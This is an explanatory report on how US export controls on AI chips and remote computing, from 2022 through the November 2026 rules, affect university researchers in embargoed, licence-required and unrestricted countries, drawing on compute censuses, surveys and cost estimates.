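# How Controls on AI Computing Power Affect Researchers Outside Allied Countries

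## What are compute controls, and which researchers do they affect?

Compute controls are legal limits on who may buy, rent or use the computing power (compute) that trains and runs AI models. The United States has the most far-reaching controls. Since October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces chip export rules, has restricted foreign sales of the most powerful AI chips, mainly to stop Chinese companies from acquiring enough of them to build the most advanced models. The rules also apply to universities, non-profit laboratories and small research teams across much of the world, including places with no stake in the rivalry between the United States and China.

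### Chips, clusters and rented computing

An AI chip is a processor built to do the large amounts of arithmetic that neural networks need. Most AI chips descend from the graphics processing unit (GPU). Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images on screens, and researchers took them up for training neural networks around 2010 to 2012. A large model needs more arithmetic than one chip can supply, so developers wire hundreds or thousands of chips into a cluster that works as a single machine. The cluster usually sits in one data centre, because passing data between distant chips is slow. Few researchers own a cluster. They rent time on a cloud provider's chips over the internet, often by the hour. The rules call this remote access, meaning that the renter uses the chip without possessing it.

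A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers, and developers measure the size of a training run by the total number of FLOP it takes. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip released in 2022, performs at best about 10^15 FLOP (a million billion) per second. A training run of 10^24 FLOP would take one H100 about 32 years, or a thousand of them a little under twelve days, even if the chips ran at full speed throughout, which they never do in practice.

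Total processing performance (TPP) measures a chip's computing capacity, regardless of the job it runs. US regulators calculate it by multiplying the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length, in bits, of the numbers it handles. For the H100, that is 989 times 16, or roughly 15,800. TPP can be added up across chips, so a regulator can set one limit for a whole data centre. The November 2026 US rule on remote access sets such a limit at 12,000,000 TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule. That is about 760 H100s.

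### Why governments control compute

A government that wants to influence who builds advanced AI could in theory control any of three technical inputs: the data a model learns from, the learning algorithms, or the computing power (compute). *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues for compute because it is easier to control. Data, algorithms and finished models are very hard to withhold because anyone who has a copy can easily make another. Chips are physical objects, so sellers can refuse to supply them, and regulators can count them and add up their speed. Large-scale training takes thousands of chips, housed in buildings that use a great deal of electricity and that officials can detect. Very few companies can make chips, since a handful of firms dominate chip design, fabrication and the lithography machines that print the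 circuits.

Rented compute is even easier to withhold than hardware, because a cloud provider can quickly close an account, while a server is hard to take back once a university owns it. Researchers with no hardware of their own are therefore the most exposed to changes in rules or company policy.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the approach has limits. Better algorithms get more capability from the same number of FLOP, so a fixed limit becomes less restrictive over time. Controls on big clusters miss narrow models that take little compute to train, some of which could be dangerous. Controls also give people a reason to evade them and excluded countries a reason to build their own supply chain. The first safeguard on the paper's list is that governments should leave small-scale computing alone. If the US rules had fully followed that advice, most academics would hardly notice them.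 But whether a chip needs a licence depends on its type and destination, so a department that wants eight H100s faces the same requirement as a company that wants eight thousand.

Governments control access to AI computing power with three instruments. Chip export controls require sellers to get a government licence before sending listed chips to certain countries or buyers. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks require providers to find out who their customers are and who owns them. For example, when the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) eased its policy on some chip sales to China in January 2026, its Federal Register rule required the receiving company to run "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to prevent unauthorised remote access. Compute thresholds impose a legal duty or restriction on any activity that uses more than a set amount of compute.

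### Three groups of researchers

The controls a researcher outside the allied countries faces depend first on their country's group. BIS publishes these lettered country groups in a table, *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*.

Group (a) consists of researchers in embargoed countries, which the table lists as Country Group D:5. These countries include China, Russia, Iran, Sudan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Haiti. The lawyers Duffy, Slack and Schroll explain in *Regulatory Impact of Arms Embargo Country Designations* that the group copies the State Department's list of countries under a US arms embargo, and any change the State Department makes carries over at once. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), an update to the embargo entries, groups Haiti with six African countries: Sudan, South Sudan, Somalia, Libya, the Democratic Republic of the Congo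 and the Central African Republic. Several of these seven are among the poorest countries in the world. Eritrea and Zimbabwe are also under embargo.

Few of these countries were listed for reasons related to AI. The embargo regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, gives the grounds for listing a country as UN Security Council sanctions, support for terrorism, laws on religious freedom and child soldiers, and US foreign policy more generally. These are reasons for refusing to sell weapons to a government or a militia, but the chip rules adopted the whole list and added Macau, so a computer scientist in Kinshasa falls into the same category as one in Beijing. For years BIS presumed that it would deny any licence for advanced chips bound for an embargoed country. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January rule with the KYC condition, replaced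 that presumption with case-by-case review for some chips, but only for China and Macau. In this respect, the scientist in Kinshasa is now worse off than the one in Beijing.

Group (b) covers countries that are under no arms embargo but for which a seller still needs a licence, such as Brazil, Indonesia and Cambodia. Cambodia is in Country Group D:1, which BIS uses for national security concerns. Morrison Foerster reports that in November 2026 BIS extended the licence requirement to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion. Diversion means passing chips, or the use of them, to a party that the rules exclude. The requirement for those five countries exempts qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States. A qualifying American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in São Paulo without a licence, subject to reporting by the exporter, but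 a Brazilian university needs a licence to install the same chips on its own campus.

Researchers in Kenya, Nigeria and Ghana belong to group (c). The US rules impose no licence requirement on chips for their countries, but these researchers still have little compute. BIS puts all three countries in Country Group B and none of them in Group D. Their absence from Group D matters because a country can be in both groups, as Egypt, Pakistan and Sudan are. A dealer may lawfully ship an H100 to Nairobi, but the buyer still has to be able to pay for it, power it and keep it running.

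Countries move between these groups, sometimes quickly. The State Department took Cambodia off the embargo list in November 2025, which moved its researchers from group (a) to group (b). Ethiopia came off in September 2026, according to allAfrica's *USA Delists Ethiopia From Arms Embargo, Reversing 2021 Tigray War Time Ban* (2026). Ethiopia has no other entry in Group D, so its researchers went straight from group (a) to group (c), but the change did not give them any more chips. Syria came off the list at the end of the same month, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US removes Syria from arms export ban*.

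Duffy and colleagues point out that the restrictions on advanced chips also apply to organisations that operate outside embargoed countries but have their headquarters in one. A Chinese company's research laboratory in Nairobi is therefore in group (a).

### Four ways a control reaches a researcher

The simplest case is outright denial, in which BIS refuses the licence or the seller assumes it would and never applies. This mostly affects group (a). Counts of refused licences will understate how often it happens, because a seller's decision not to apply leaves no record.

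In group (b) the licence may well be granted, but someone has to apply for it, describe the buyer and the intended use, and wait. The delay and paperwork are a nuisance to a company with an export lawyer on staff, but a more serious problem for a laboratory on a two-year grant, which would lose a quarter of its grant period to a six-month wait. Customer checks place a similar but smaller burden on researchers who rent computing power.

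A provider over-complies when, to avoid risk or cost, it refuses customers or services that the law permits. A small laboratory might be worth a few hundred dollars a month to a provider, while a mistake about who is behind the account could cost far more. Shivam Kumar, a law student at the University of Allahabad, writes in Völkerrechtsblog's *Rationed Intelligence* (2026) that losing the American market would threaten the survival of most technology firms, and that foreign firms therefore comply with US rules even where their own countries' laws don't require it. Duffy and colleagues advise companies to check whether their business partners are located in, funded by or controlled by embargoed countries. That is sound legal advice, but a busy provider may find it easiest to turn away anyone whose paperwork raises a question. Over-compliance can therefore affect group (c), whose members the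 law does not restrict.

The last channel is higher prices or scarcity. Sellers pass on the cost of compliance, and dealers may leave markets too small to justify the effort. The effect could be large, but it is the hardest of the four to measure. Chips were already expensive and scarce in most of these countries before October 2022, and demand from big AI companies would have kept them so anyway. Attributing a Kenyan university's lack of chips to the controls therefore requires an estimate of what it would have had without them.

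### Security, access and a conjecture

The controls are meant to protect security, and critics object mainly that they limit access. BIS (2026) said in its press release on the November 2026 rule that the aim was to ensure that existing restrictions "cannot be circumvented through remote computing arrangements" in third countries. On this view, a Chinese company that may not import a chip should not be able to rent the same chip across a border. BIS also committed the United States to promoting American technology worldwide for "legitimate commercial purposes", so officials place some value on access, though the release does not mention research.

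Kumar frames access as a question of international law. In Kumar's account, one state, acting alone, ranks all the others by how far it trusts them with the basic equipment of a new economy, and those countries have no forum in which to contest their ranking. The three tiers Kumar describes are out of date. They come from the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS declined to enforce from May of that year and rescinded in November 2026. The complaint about procedure has held up better. The licence requirement for Brazil took effect on 19 November 2026, the day BIS published it, and the public comment period runs until January 2027.

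Controls may push researchers toward providers that are less careful about who their customers are or how safe their models are. If this conjecture is right, refusing researchers access to compute gives up research for less security than it appears to, because they continue their work on systems with weaker safeguards, where regulators cannot see it. Sastry and colleagues count visibility, the ability to track who is developing and using advanced AI, among the main things compute governance can provide, and it depends on users staying with providers that regulators can see.

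The conjecture depends on four claims, any of which could be false. The control, rather than lack of money, must have cut the researcher off. The researcher must then have changed provider rather than giving up or using a smaller model. The control must be the reason for the change, although a Chinese provider might have been cheaper anyway. And the new provider must actually be less careful, not just reputed to be. The strength of the evidence varies among the three groups. A researcher in group (a) who lost an account and opened another with a Chinese company is a fairly clear case of the controls causing a switch. In group (c), no rule stands in the way and price alone could explain the same switch, so it is weak evidence about the controls unless an American provider had turned the researcher away first.

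## How much computing power do these researchers have, controls aside?

If a shortage of computing power began before the controls, or exists where no control applies, the controls did not cause it. The earliest worldwide count of rentable AI chips dates from October 2023, a year after the first US restrictions, so it does not measure what Chinese universities had before the restrictions. It is a usable baseline for the many countries the rules did not yet cover, and researchers in most of those countries had very little computing power.

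### Where the chips are

In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins counted the cloud regions of six large providers (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent). A cloud region is a group of linked data centres near a named city, and customers choose which region their work runs in. The three researchers used the providers' websites and customer interfaces to record whether each region rented out any of five Nvidia chip models. They also interviewed ten people from cloud companies, research and policy.

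Lehdonvirta and colleagues found 187 cloud regions in 39 countries, and 30 of those countries had at least one region with GPUs. China had 27 GPU regions, the United States 22, and all other countries together 52. They sorted countries by the best chip on offer. Seventeen formed the "Compute North", where customers could rent an A100 (Nvidia's flagship chip of 2020) or an H100, which are suited to training large models. Thirteen formed the "Compute South", with nothing newer than the V100 of 2017, which is better suited to running finished models. The rest of the world was the "Compute Desert", with no GPUs to rent from the cloud companies surveyed. Every low-income country was in the Desert, but so were Norway, Finland and Qatar.

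| Country (October 2023) | Cloud regions | Regions with GPUs | Best GPU for rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 | 22 | H100 |
| China | 36 | 27 | A100 |
| Singapore | 6 | 5 | A100 |
| Brazil | 5 | 1 | V100 |
| Indonesia | 5 | 2 | V100 |
| Thailand | 3 | 2 | V100 |
| Malaysia | 1 | 1 | V100 |
| South Africa | 3 | 1 | V100 |
| Kenya, Nigeria, Ghana | 0 | 0 | none |
| Russia, Iran | 0 | 0 | none |

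Export controls explain why China lacks H100s, but Lehdonvirta and colleagues point out that they cannot explain the old chips elsewhere. Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand had nothing better than V100s three years before BIS required a licence for chips going there. Interviewees gave commercial reasons. Nvidia's distribution is strongest in the United States, so new chips go to data centres there first. Few customers train large models, and a provider gets more use out of "a few super units" than out of small clusters spread around the world.

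The census records where chips sit, not who rents them, which seriously limits it as a measure of what researchers can use. Lehdonvirta and colleagues designed it to find out which governments could regulate AI through data centres on their own soil. A Kenyan with a budget can rent a GPU in Frankfurt, and the interviewees thought that most developers could send training work to American regions with little loss of performance. The census also omits quantities, which the companies keep confidential, so a region with ten GPUs counts the same as one with ten thousand. The OECD has since adopted the method, and its *The geography of AI compute* acknowledges the same gap. In the OECD's newer classification, the V100 can adapt existing models as well as run them. Much academic work consists of these tasks, so a country in the Compute South may be better placed for research than the label suggests.

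The Oxford group repeated the count in 2025 with nine providers and found 132 regions with AI chips, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. The regions were in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suitable for training. Brazil was the only such country in South America and South Africa the only one in Africa. The 2023 census had also found GPUs in Argentina, Chile and Peru, but all three had only V100s, so the difference may come from a change in which chips the researchers counted. Either way, coverage had not widened. American companies run 87 of the 132 regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*.

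Estimates of quantity are rougher, but they suggest that countries outside the United States and China have only a small share of the world's computing power. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites data from the research group Epoch AI that put about three quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance in the United States and about 15% in China. That leaves roughly a tenth for all other countries, including rich allies. The Guardian Nigeria's *African infrastructure boom fails to close global 'compute' gap* quotes a speaker at an industry discussion who put Africa's share at around 0.2%, but it gives no method for the figure.

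*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examines who operates data centres outside the United States. It covers 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, compiled from news articles, government announcements and industry reports up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operate 18% of the projects but 48% by investment value, which the paper uses as a stand-in for computing capacity. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share of value rises to 56%. Chinese companies operate 8% of all projects and 5% by value, probably an underestimate because little Chinese information is public. All these shares are uncertain because Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for 53% of projects. Kenya is one of five countries with both American and Chinese operators, while the Chinese presence is stronger in Ghana, Zambia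 and Senegal. A Kenyan researcher who rents from an American-run facility depends on how an American company interprets US rules, even though those rules let the chips into Kenya.

### What a university researcher can use

Academics everywhere are short of chips, including those in the United States. For *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024, recruiting them by word of mouth, on Twitter and in university Slack channels. About 60% were PhD students. Respondents could typically use four GPUs for days at a time on a single project. Training a one-billion-parameter language model on four A100s takes 18 days even with efficient settings, so only respondents who could keep their GPUs for weeks could have done it. The most common chips were the A100, the RTX 3090 (a gaming card) and the A6000 (a workstation card). Only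 10% of respondents could use an H100.

In the same questionnaire, 85% of respondents reported having no monthly budget for cloud compute, though they may still have had other computing power. Khandelwal and colleagues estimate that a machine with eight A100s costs under $200,000 to buy, while reserving an equivalent one from Amazon for five years costs about $650,000. Universities that can raise the money therefore tend to buy, and a licence requirement on imports applies to those purchases.

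The survey had only fifty respondents, all volunteers, and people frustrated by a lack of GPUs may have been more willing to answer. Khandelwal and colleagues do not break the results down by country, so the four-GPU figure cannot be applied to universities in Ghana or Indonesia. Two replies suggest how much access varies. A respondent in Oman wrote that "finding GPUs in the Middle East is challenging", while one in Switzerland expected a shared national system with 10,000 H100s. The survey remains a standard reference, and *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) still relied on it in November 2026. That paper added that researchers at the most research-intensive US universities took about three quarters of the computing time on national shared machines between 2014 and 2023, so some of the inequality between universities in different countries also exists within the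 United States.

### The 5% figure for Africa

Writers on African AI often repeat that only 5% of the continent's AI practitioners have the computing power they need. The earliest source appears to be *Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power it needs* (Tsado and Lee, 2024), a guest post on the UN Development Programme's website. Alexander Tsado co-founded Alliance4ai, which campaigns for African AI capacity, and Celina Lee founded Zindi, a platform where data scientists compete to solve problems. They write that they analysed "compute usage data" on 11,000 Zindi members. One percent had GPUs on their own premises, and another 4% could pay for cloud GPUs, mostly with about $1,000 a month. The other 95% used either Google Colab, which offers limited free GPU time, or laptops without GPUs.

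Retellings have made the 5% figure sound firmer than it is. ITWeb Brainstorm, a South African magazine, calls the analysis a survey and refers to "those polled", but Tsado and Lee mention no questionnaire. They also don't date the data, define adequate access or explain how they knew what hardware people used. World Economic Forum material describes the 5% as the share of "AI innovators" with "reliable access to advanced compute", but Tsado and Lee counted members of one platform, Zindi, who had any GPU beyond the free kind. Many Zindi members are probably students or hobbyists who don't need an A100, and some may have university access that the data missed.

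One of the supporting numbers also looks wrong. Tsado and Lee say $1,000 a month buys about two hours a day on an A100, or roughly $17 an hour. The Amazon price Khandelwal and colleagues quote, for a five-year reservation, works out at about $15 an hour for a machine with eight A100s, or under $2 per chip. Renting by the hour costs more, but not nine times more, so the two hours may refer to the whole eight-chip machine. The 5% is best read as an estimate by two well-placed people with an interest in the answer. It is good evidence that most African data scientists on one platform had no paid access to GPUs, but poor evidence for a continent-wide percentage.

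The Science for Africa Foundation's mapping (2026) is better documented, though it asks about institutions, not individuals. In March and April 2026 the foundation received 118 submissions from research institutions in 28 African countries and kept 67 after checking their quality. These averaged 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 3 for readiness to do computing-heavy science. The foundation blames a weak "ecosystem" more than a lack of hardware alone, including weaknesses in electricity, connectivity, procurement, funding and skills.

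### What a national model would cost

A government could in principle buy computing power that its universities cannot afford. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues, 2025) estimates what Brazil or Mexico would pay to train a language model good enough for schools, courts and public offices, though not as good as the world's best. The estimate is based on DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download), and assumes a training run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

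The number of chips is the total FLOP divided by the length of the run in seconds, the chip's peak speed, and 0.552, the fraction of peak speed that Malagon and colleagues expect in practice. A 90-day run takes about 350 H100s and a 150-day run about 210. They price an H100 at $33,000, add 30% for the rest of the machine, and add electricity. The total is $8–14 million with H100s and $19–32 million with A100s, which are cheaper per chip but much slower. They estimate that a government could reasonably spend at most $52 million, based on a Mexican public internet programme. These totals are more than a laboratory could afford. Even the lowest is about a hundred times the price of the $85,000 machine with four A100s that Khandelwal and colleagues describe.

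The estimate is probably low. Malagon and colleagues use the H100's speed on 8-bit numbers but the A100's speed on 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek did train in 8-bit, but a team that could not do so would need about twice as many H100s, at $17–28 million, and would lose most of the advantage over A100s. The totals also leave out staff, buildings, data, failed runs and Brazil's 16% import duty. Malagon and colleagues write that the duty adds millions, yet their cost table gives almost identical totals for the two countries. With the duty included, the Brazilian H100 run would cost roughly $10–16 million.

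Malagon and colleagues conclude that export controls are not the bottleneck, because a few hundred or a few thousand chips is far below the AI Diffusion Rule's cap of 50,000 per country. That rule is no longer in force, but the conclusion still holds for Mexico, which is not among the five countries that BIS brought under the licence requirement in November 2026. In Brazil, it now depends on whether and how quickly BIS approves a licence application.

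### Separating the other causes

Price limits what these researchers can buy. In September 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues found new H100s priced at $30,000 each and A100s at $19,000, not including the rest of the machine. In a forecast that Android Authority reported in December 2026, the market researcher IDC estimated that supply agreements and AI orders had tied up about half of the world's memory-chip capacity. That shortage raises the cost of ordinary university servers as well as AI clusters, and it would do so even without export controls.

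Chips and cloud services are usually priced in dollars, so if the local currency halves in value, a grant in that currency buys half as many GPU hours. Cloud companies also often ask for an international payment card, which many students do not have and banks in some countries restrict. None of the surveys above covered payment, so its effect is plausible but unmeasured.

Electricity is a smaller expense than its prominence in the debate suggests, at least where the supply is reliable. On Malagon and colleagues' assumptions, a machine with eight A100s draws about four kilowatts including cooling. At the Brazilian industrial rate they use, that costs about $4,000 a year, or around 2% of the purchase price. Outages are the bigger problem, because the university must either pay for batteries or a generator, or lose work whenever the power fails.

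Network delay matters less for training than for running services. GSMA's *Bridging the new digital divide* attributes long delays in Africa's data traffic to the small number of submarine cables serving the continent, and Lehdonvirta and colleagues' interviewees agreed that delay harms products such as voice assistants. Delay barely affects a training job running overseas, but sending the data there can still be slow and expensive for someone working with satellite images or medical scans. The Decoder reports that two Kenyan start-ups, Qhala and Amini, rent overseas capacity at night, when it is cheaper.

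A shortage of skilled staff may be the problem that money takes longest to fix, since someone has to install a cluster, share it out fairly and repair it. Channing and Ghosh (2025) go further in *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem*, arguing that social and institutional factors often limit scientific uses of AI more than technical factors such as computing power. They give examples but don't measure how much each factor contributes, and no such measurement exists for the countries discussed here.

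### How much could the controls explain?

A licence requirement can only stop purchases that someone would otherwise have made. This makes it possible to put rough upper limits on its effect, but only by comparing countries.

In group (c), where US rules require no licence, the direct effect is close to zero. If Tsado and Lee are roughly right, 95% of the data scientists they looked at neither owned a GPU nor paid for one, and few of them could have been refused one. Over-compliance could affect the remaining 5%, as well as some people who might have paid if a provider had accepted them. It could be serious for them, but it cannot account for most of the shortage.

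The controls explain almost none of the existing gap in computing power for the five countries that BIS added to group (b) in November 2026, because the gap is older than the licence requirement. From now on, the controls will mainly affect institutions with enough money to import chips, such as a ministry planning a national model or a university buying its first A100 server. Cambodia has been under restrictions for longer, but it had no GPU region in 2023, and neither did many poor countries that faced no restriction.

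The law affects members of group (a) differently. It is an absolute barrier for the poorest, but removing it would change little in the short run, since Kenya and Ghana, which did not face that barrier, also had no GPU regions in 2023. Russia and Iran had none from the six providers, but both are under much wider sanctions, so the chip rules are only partly to blame.

The controls explain more of the shortage of computing power in China than in other countries. Chinese cloud providers offered V100s, which the rules did not restrict, and some A100s bought before the controls took effect, but no H100s. TIME cautions that China may still have had some H100s, since smugglers were bringing in restricted chips. The controls probably account for most of the difference in chip generation between Chinese and American clouds. They explain less of the shortage that individual academics face, because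 nine in ten of the researchers who answered Khandelwal and colleagues' survey had no H100s either.

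## Which countries do the chip export controls reach?

Whether US law allows an AI server to be shipped to a university depends on the chip, the destination and where the buyer has its headquarters. BIS has changed the list of countries several times since 2022, but the number of countries on it is a poor guide to how many universities need a licence.

### How an order comes to need a licence

The exporter first classifies the chip against the Commerce Control List, BIS's catalogue of controlled goods. AI chips fall under entry 3A090, and servers that contain them under 4A090. Since November 2023 the strictest part of 3A090 has covered any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also covers chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) is at least 5.92. Without the density test, a manufacturer could avoid the limit by selling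 several small, dense chips in place of a large one.

Nvidia's V100 falls outside the control because it has a TPP of 2,000 and a low performance density. The A100, at 4,992, is just over the TPP limit, and the H100 has more than three times the limit. The limit stays the same as chips age, so a second-hand A100 bought in 2026 needs the same licence as a new one did in 2023.

The exporter next checks the destination. The licence requirement applies to BIS's country groups D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology concerns, which includes Egypt, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia) and D:5 (arms embargoes). It also applies to Macau and, since November 2026, to five countries that BIS named individually. The exporter then checks the buyer's headquarters and ownership, because exports to an organisation with its headquarters or ultimate parent company in Macau or an embargoed country need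 a licence wherever the organisation operates.

If an order needs a licence, the dealer applies for one and BIS consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. Under a presumption of denial, the agencies refuse the licence unless the applicant gives them a strong reason to approve it. Under case-by-case review, they weigh the buyer, the use and the security arrangements without that presumption. A dealer can skip the application only if the order fits a licence exception, a standing permission with its own conditions.

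In its January 2026 rule, BIS estimated that a licence application takes 29.7 minutes to complete. That covers the form, but not gathering evidence about the buyer or waiting for a decision, which make up most of the burden a laboratory would notice.

### Why the rules cover chips made in Taiwan

Most AI chips never pass through the United States. TSMC in Taiwan makes Nvidia's, which often go straight from Asia to the customer. BIS claims authority over them through the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to a good made abroad if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or of a factory whose essential equipment is itself a direct product of such technology or software. Advanced chip factories everywhere use American design software and machines, so the rule covers almost every powerful AI chip. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026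 rule kept this provision's worldwide scope.

A dealer in Dubai needs a US licence to sell an H100 to a buyer in Vietnam, even if neither the dealer nor the chip has ever been in the United States. US law also covers re-exports (shipments from one foreign country to another) and some transfers within a country. If a Kenyan university gave its old server to a partner in Juba or Kinshasa, it would be re-exporting a controlled item and would need a US licence. Universities that share equipment across borders could easily break this rule without knowing it.

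The November rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also affects chip designers. Chip factories must presume that certain large, advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips unless someone shows otherwise. The rule reduces the number of ways to overcome that presumption when the designer is in a country with a licence requirement. This is mainly a problem for chip companies, but it could also affect a university spin-off in Malaysia or Brazil.

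### The 2022 and 2023 rules

The October 2022 rule applied to China. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) states that the rule was meant to keep advanced chips from foreign military and intelligence services that would use them for weapons modelling, battlefield decisions and mass surveillance. The rule treated Chinese defence laboratories and linguistics departments alike. Dealers could still ship the same chips to Vietnam, Kenya or the Democratic Republic of the Congo without a licence.

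The controls reached many more countries on 17 November 2023, when BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) took effect. The rule extended the licence requirement from China to the rest of groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. It also changed the technical limits, because Nvidia had been selling China chips slowed just enough to escape the old limits. Finally, it introduced the worldwide headquarters test. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* explains that this test was a measure against circumvention. BIS later pointed to press reports of Chinese companies buying controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where no licence was required.

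The extension of the controls to Country Group D:5, which covers countries under US arms embargoes, put the Democratic Republic of the Congo under the same presumption of denial as China. BIS described the added destinations as countries of concern that the 2022 rule had missed.

### The Diffusion Rule and its exception for small orders

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last week, would have required a licence to send advanced chips to any country. BIS reasoned that chips could be stolen or diverted even in allied countries. It also accepted that the world could not enjoy the full benefits of AI unless trustworthy organisations abroad could get chips in large quantities. The rule therefore based the review of each application on the destination's sensitivity, the amount of computing power and the buyer's security.

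In practice, the AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies and partners, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan, could buy chips almost freely. Licence applications for Macau and the embargoed countries still faced a presumption of denial. The middle tier held everyone else, more than 120 countries according to the investment newsletter article *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026). It included Switzerland, Poland and Israel as well as Kenya, Vietnam and Brazil. Each country in this tier was capped at roughly 50,000 H100s in total from 2025 to 2027, though companies that met strict security standards could get more through a separate authorisation for data centres.

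Few universities would have come near the caps, which attracted most of the criticism. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists three new licence exceptions in the rule. One of them, Low Processing Performance, let any buyer outside Macau and the embargoed countries import up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s (just over 200 eight-chip servers). These orders did not count toward the country's cap. When it announced the rule, the Biden White House said that most chip orders fell under this limit, especially those from universities, medical institutions and research organisations.

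The allowance was very large by academic standards. Malagon and colleagues estimated that a national language model would need about 350 H100s, only a fifth of one buyer's allowance for one year. On paper, the rule that required licences for the most countries also exempted nearly every university outside the embargoed countries.

A smuggler can get around a small-order exception by splitting a large order among several buyers, each just under the limit. How much this would have mattered depends on how often chips are diverted and by whom.

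Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule, but that month the Trump administration announced that BIS would not enforce it, so the exception was never tested. According to Morrison Foerster, industry and several US partners had protested, and for the next eighteen months it was unclear which parts of the rule still applied. In practice, countries like Kenya and Indonesia again had no licence requirement, while the controls on China and the other embargoed countries stayed in place. The small-order exception remained in the regulations, but a cautious dealer might not have relied on it after the government said it would not enforce the rule.

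### The three changes of 2026

The first change of 2026 came in January, when the United States moved to case-by-case review of chip exports to China and Macau. The change covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips such as the H100 qualify, but the newer Blackwell generation is too powerful.

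The conditions suit bulk sales better than a university's order. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay American customers' orders, and that total shipments of the chip to China and Macau will stay below half of what it sells in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test the chips in the United States. The chips must also be shipped from the United States, a requirement that Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* connects to a 25% tariff the government collects when they arrive from the factory. Meeting these conditions may be worthwhile for a sale of ten thousand chips, but for a server with eight it could cost the dealer more than the sale would earn. Chinese academics are therefore more likely to benefit by renting from a large company that imports in bulk. BIS expected only about 100 more applications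 a year.

The same rule contains a shorter list that would suit researchers in the poorer embargoed countries much better. Applicants have to disclose any remote users in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, evidently the places that worried BIS. The list omits the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Haiti and the Central African Republic, but BIS kept the presumption of denial for chip shipments to all three and gave no reason in its explanation of the rule.

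The Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 headquarters test into a new part of the regulations, so when BIS stopped enforcing that rule, exporters asked whether the test still applied to foreign subsidiaries. In May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that it did. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes this as a clarification, not a new restriction. Quartz (2026) reported that the practical question was whether Chinese AI companies had been buying high-end chips through their operations in countries such as Malaysia.

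The guidance concerns companies, but the wording of the test is broader. As written, it could cover the overseas campus of a Chinese university, such as Xiamen University's in Malaysia, even if most of its students and staff are Malaysian. BIS made one allowance, which let legitimate data-centre operators keep using, until further notice, chips they already had.

The November 2026 rule formally deleted most of the Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide licence requirement, the tiers and the controls on model weights. Morrison Foerster reports that it also restored the licence requirement for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. The requirement also extends to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American buyers. A separate part of the rule restricts remote access by companies from Macau and embargoed countries.

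Gayed presents the rule as huge deregulation, which is fair for American cloud companies but less so for universities. Universities in Kenya and Ghana are now free of a licence requirement that nobody had enforced. But the rule also removed the small-order exception, which Gayed lists among the deletions, so universities in Vietnam and Indonesia now need a licence even for a single H100.

BIS cited diversion as its reason for choosing the five countries but did not publish evidence for each one, as Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out. Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand are regional centres for electronics trade or manufacturing, so concern about diversion there is at least understandable. The choice of Brazil is harder to explain. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI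 chips* (2026) gives a data centre under construction at the port of Pecém as the most likely reason. If that is correct, Brazilian universities need licences because of one commercial project that they have no part in.

The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS has also threatened import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system for governments that tolerate evasion. A university planning a purchase for 2028 cannot be sure which countries will be subject to licence requirements by then.

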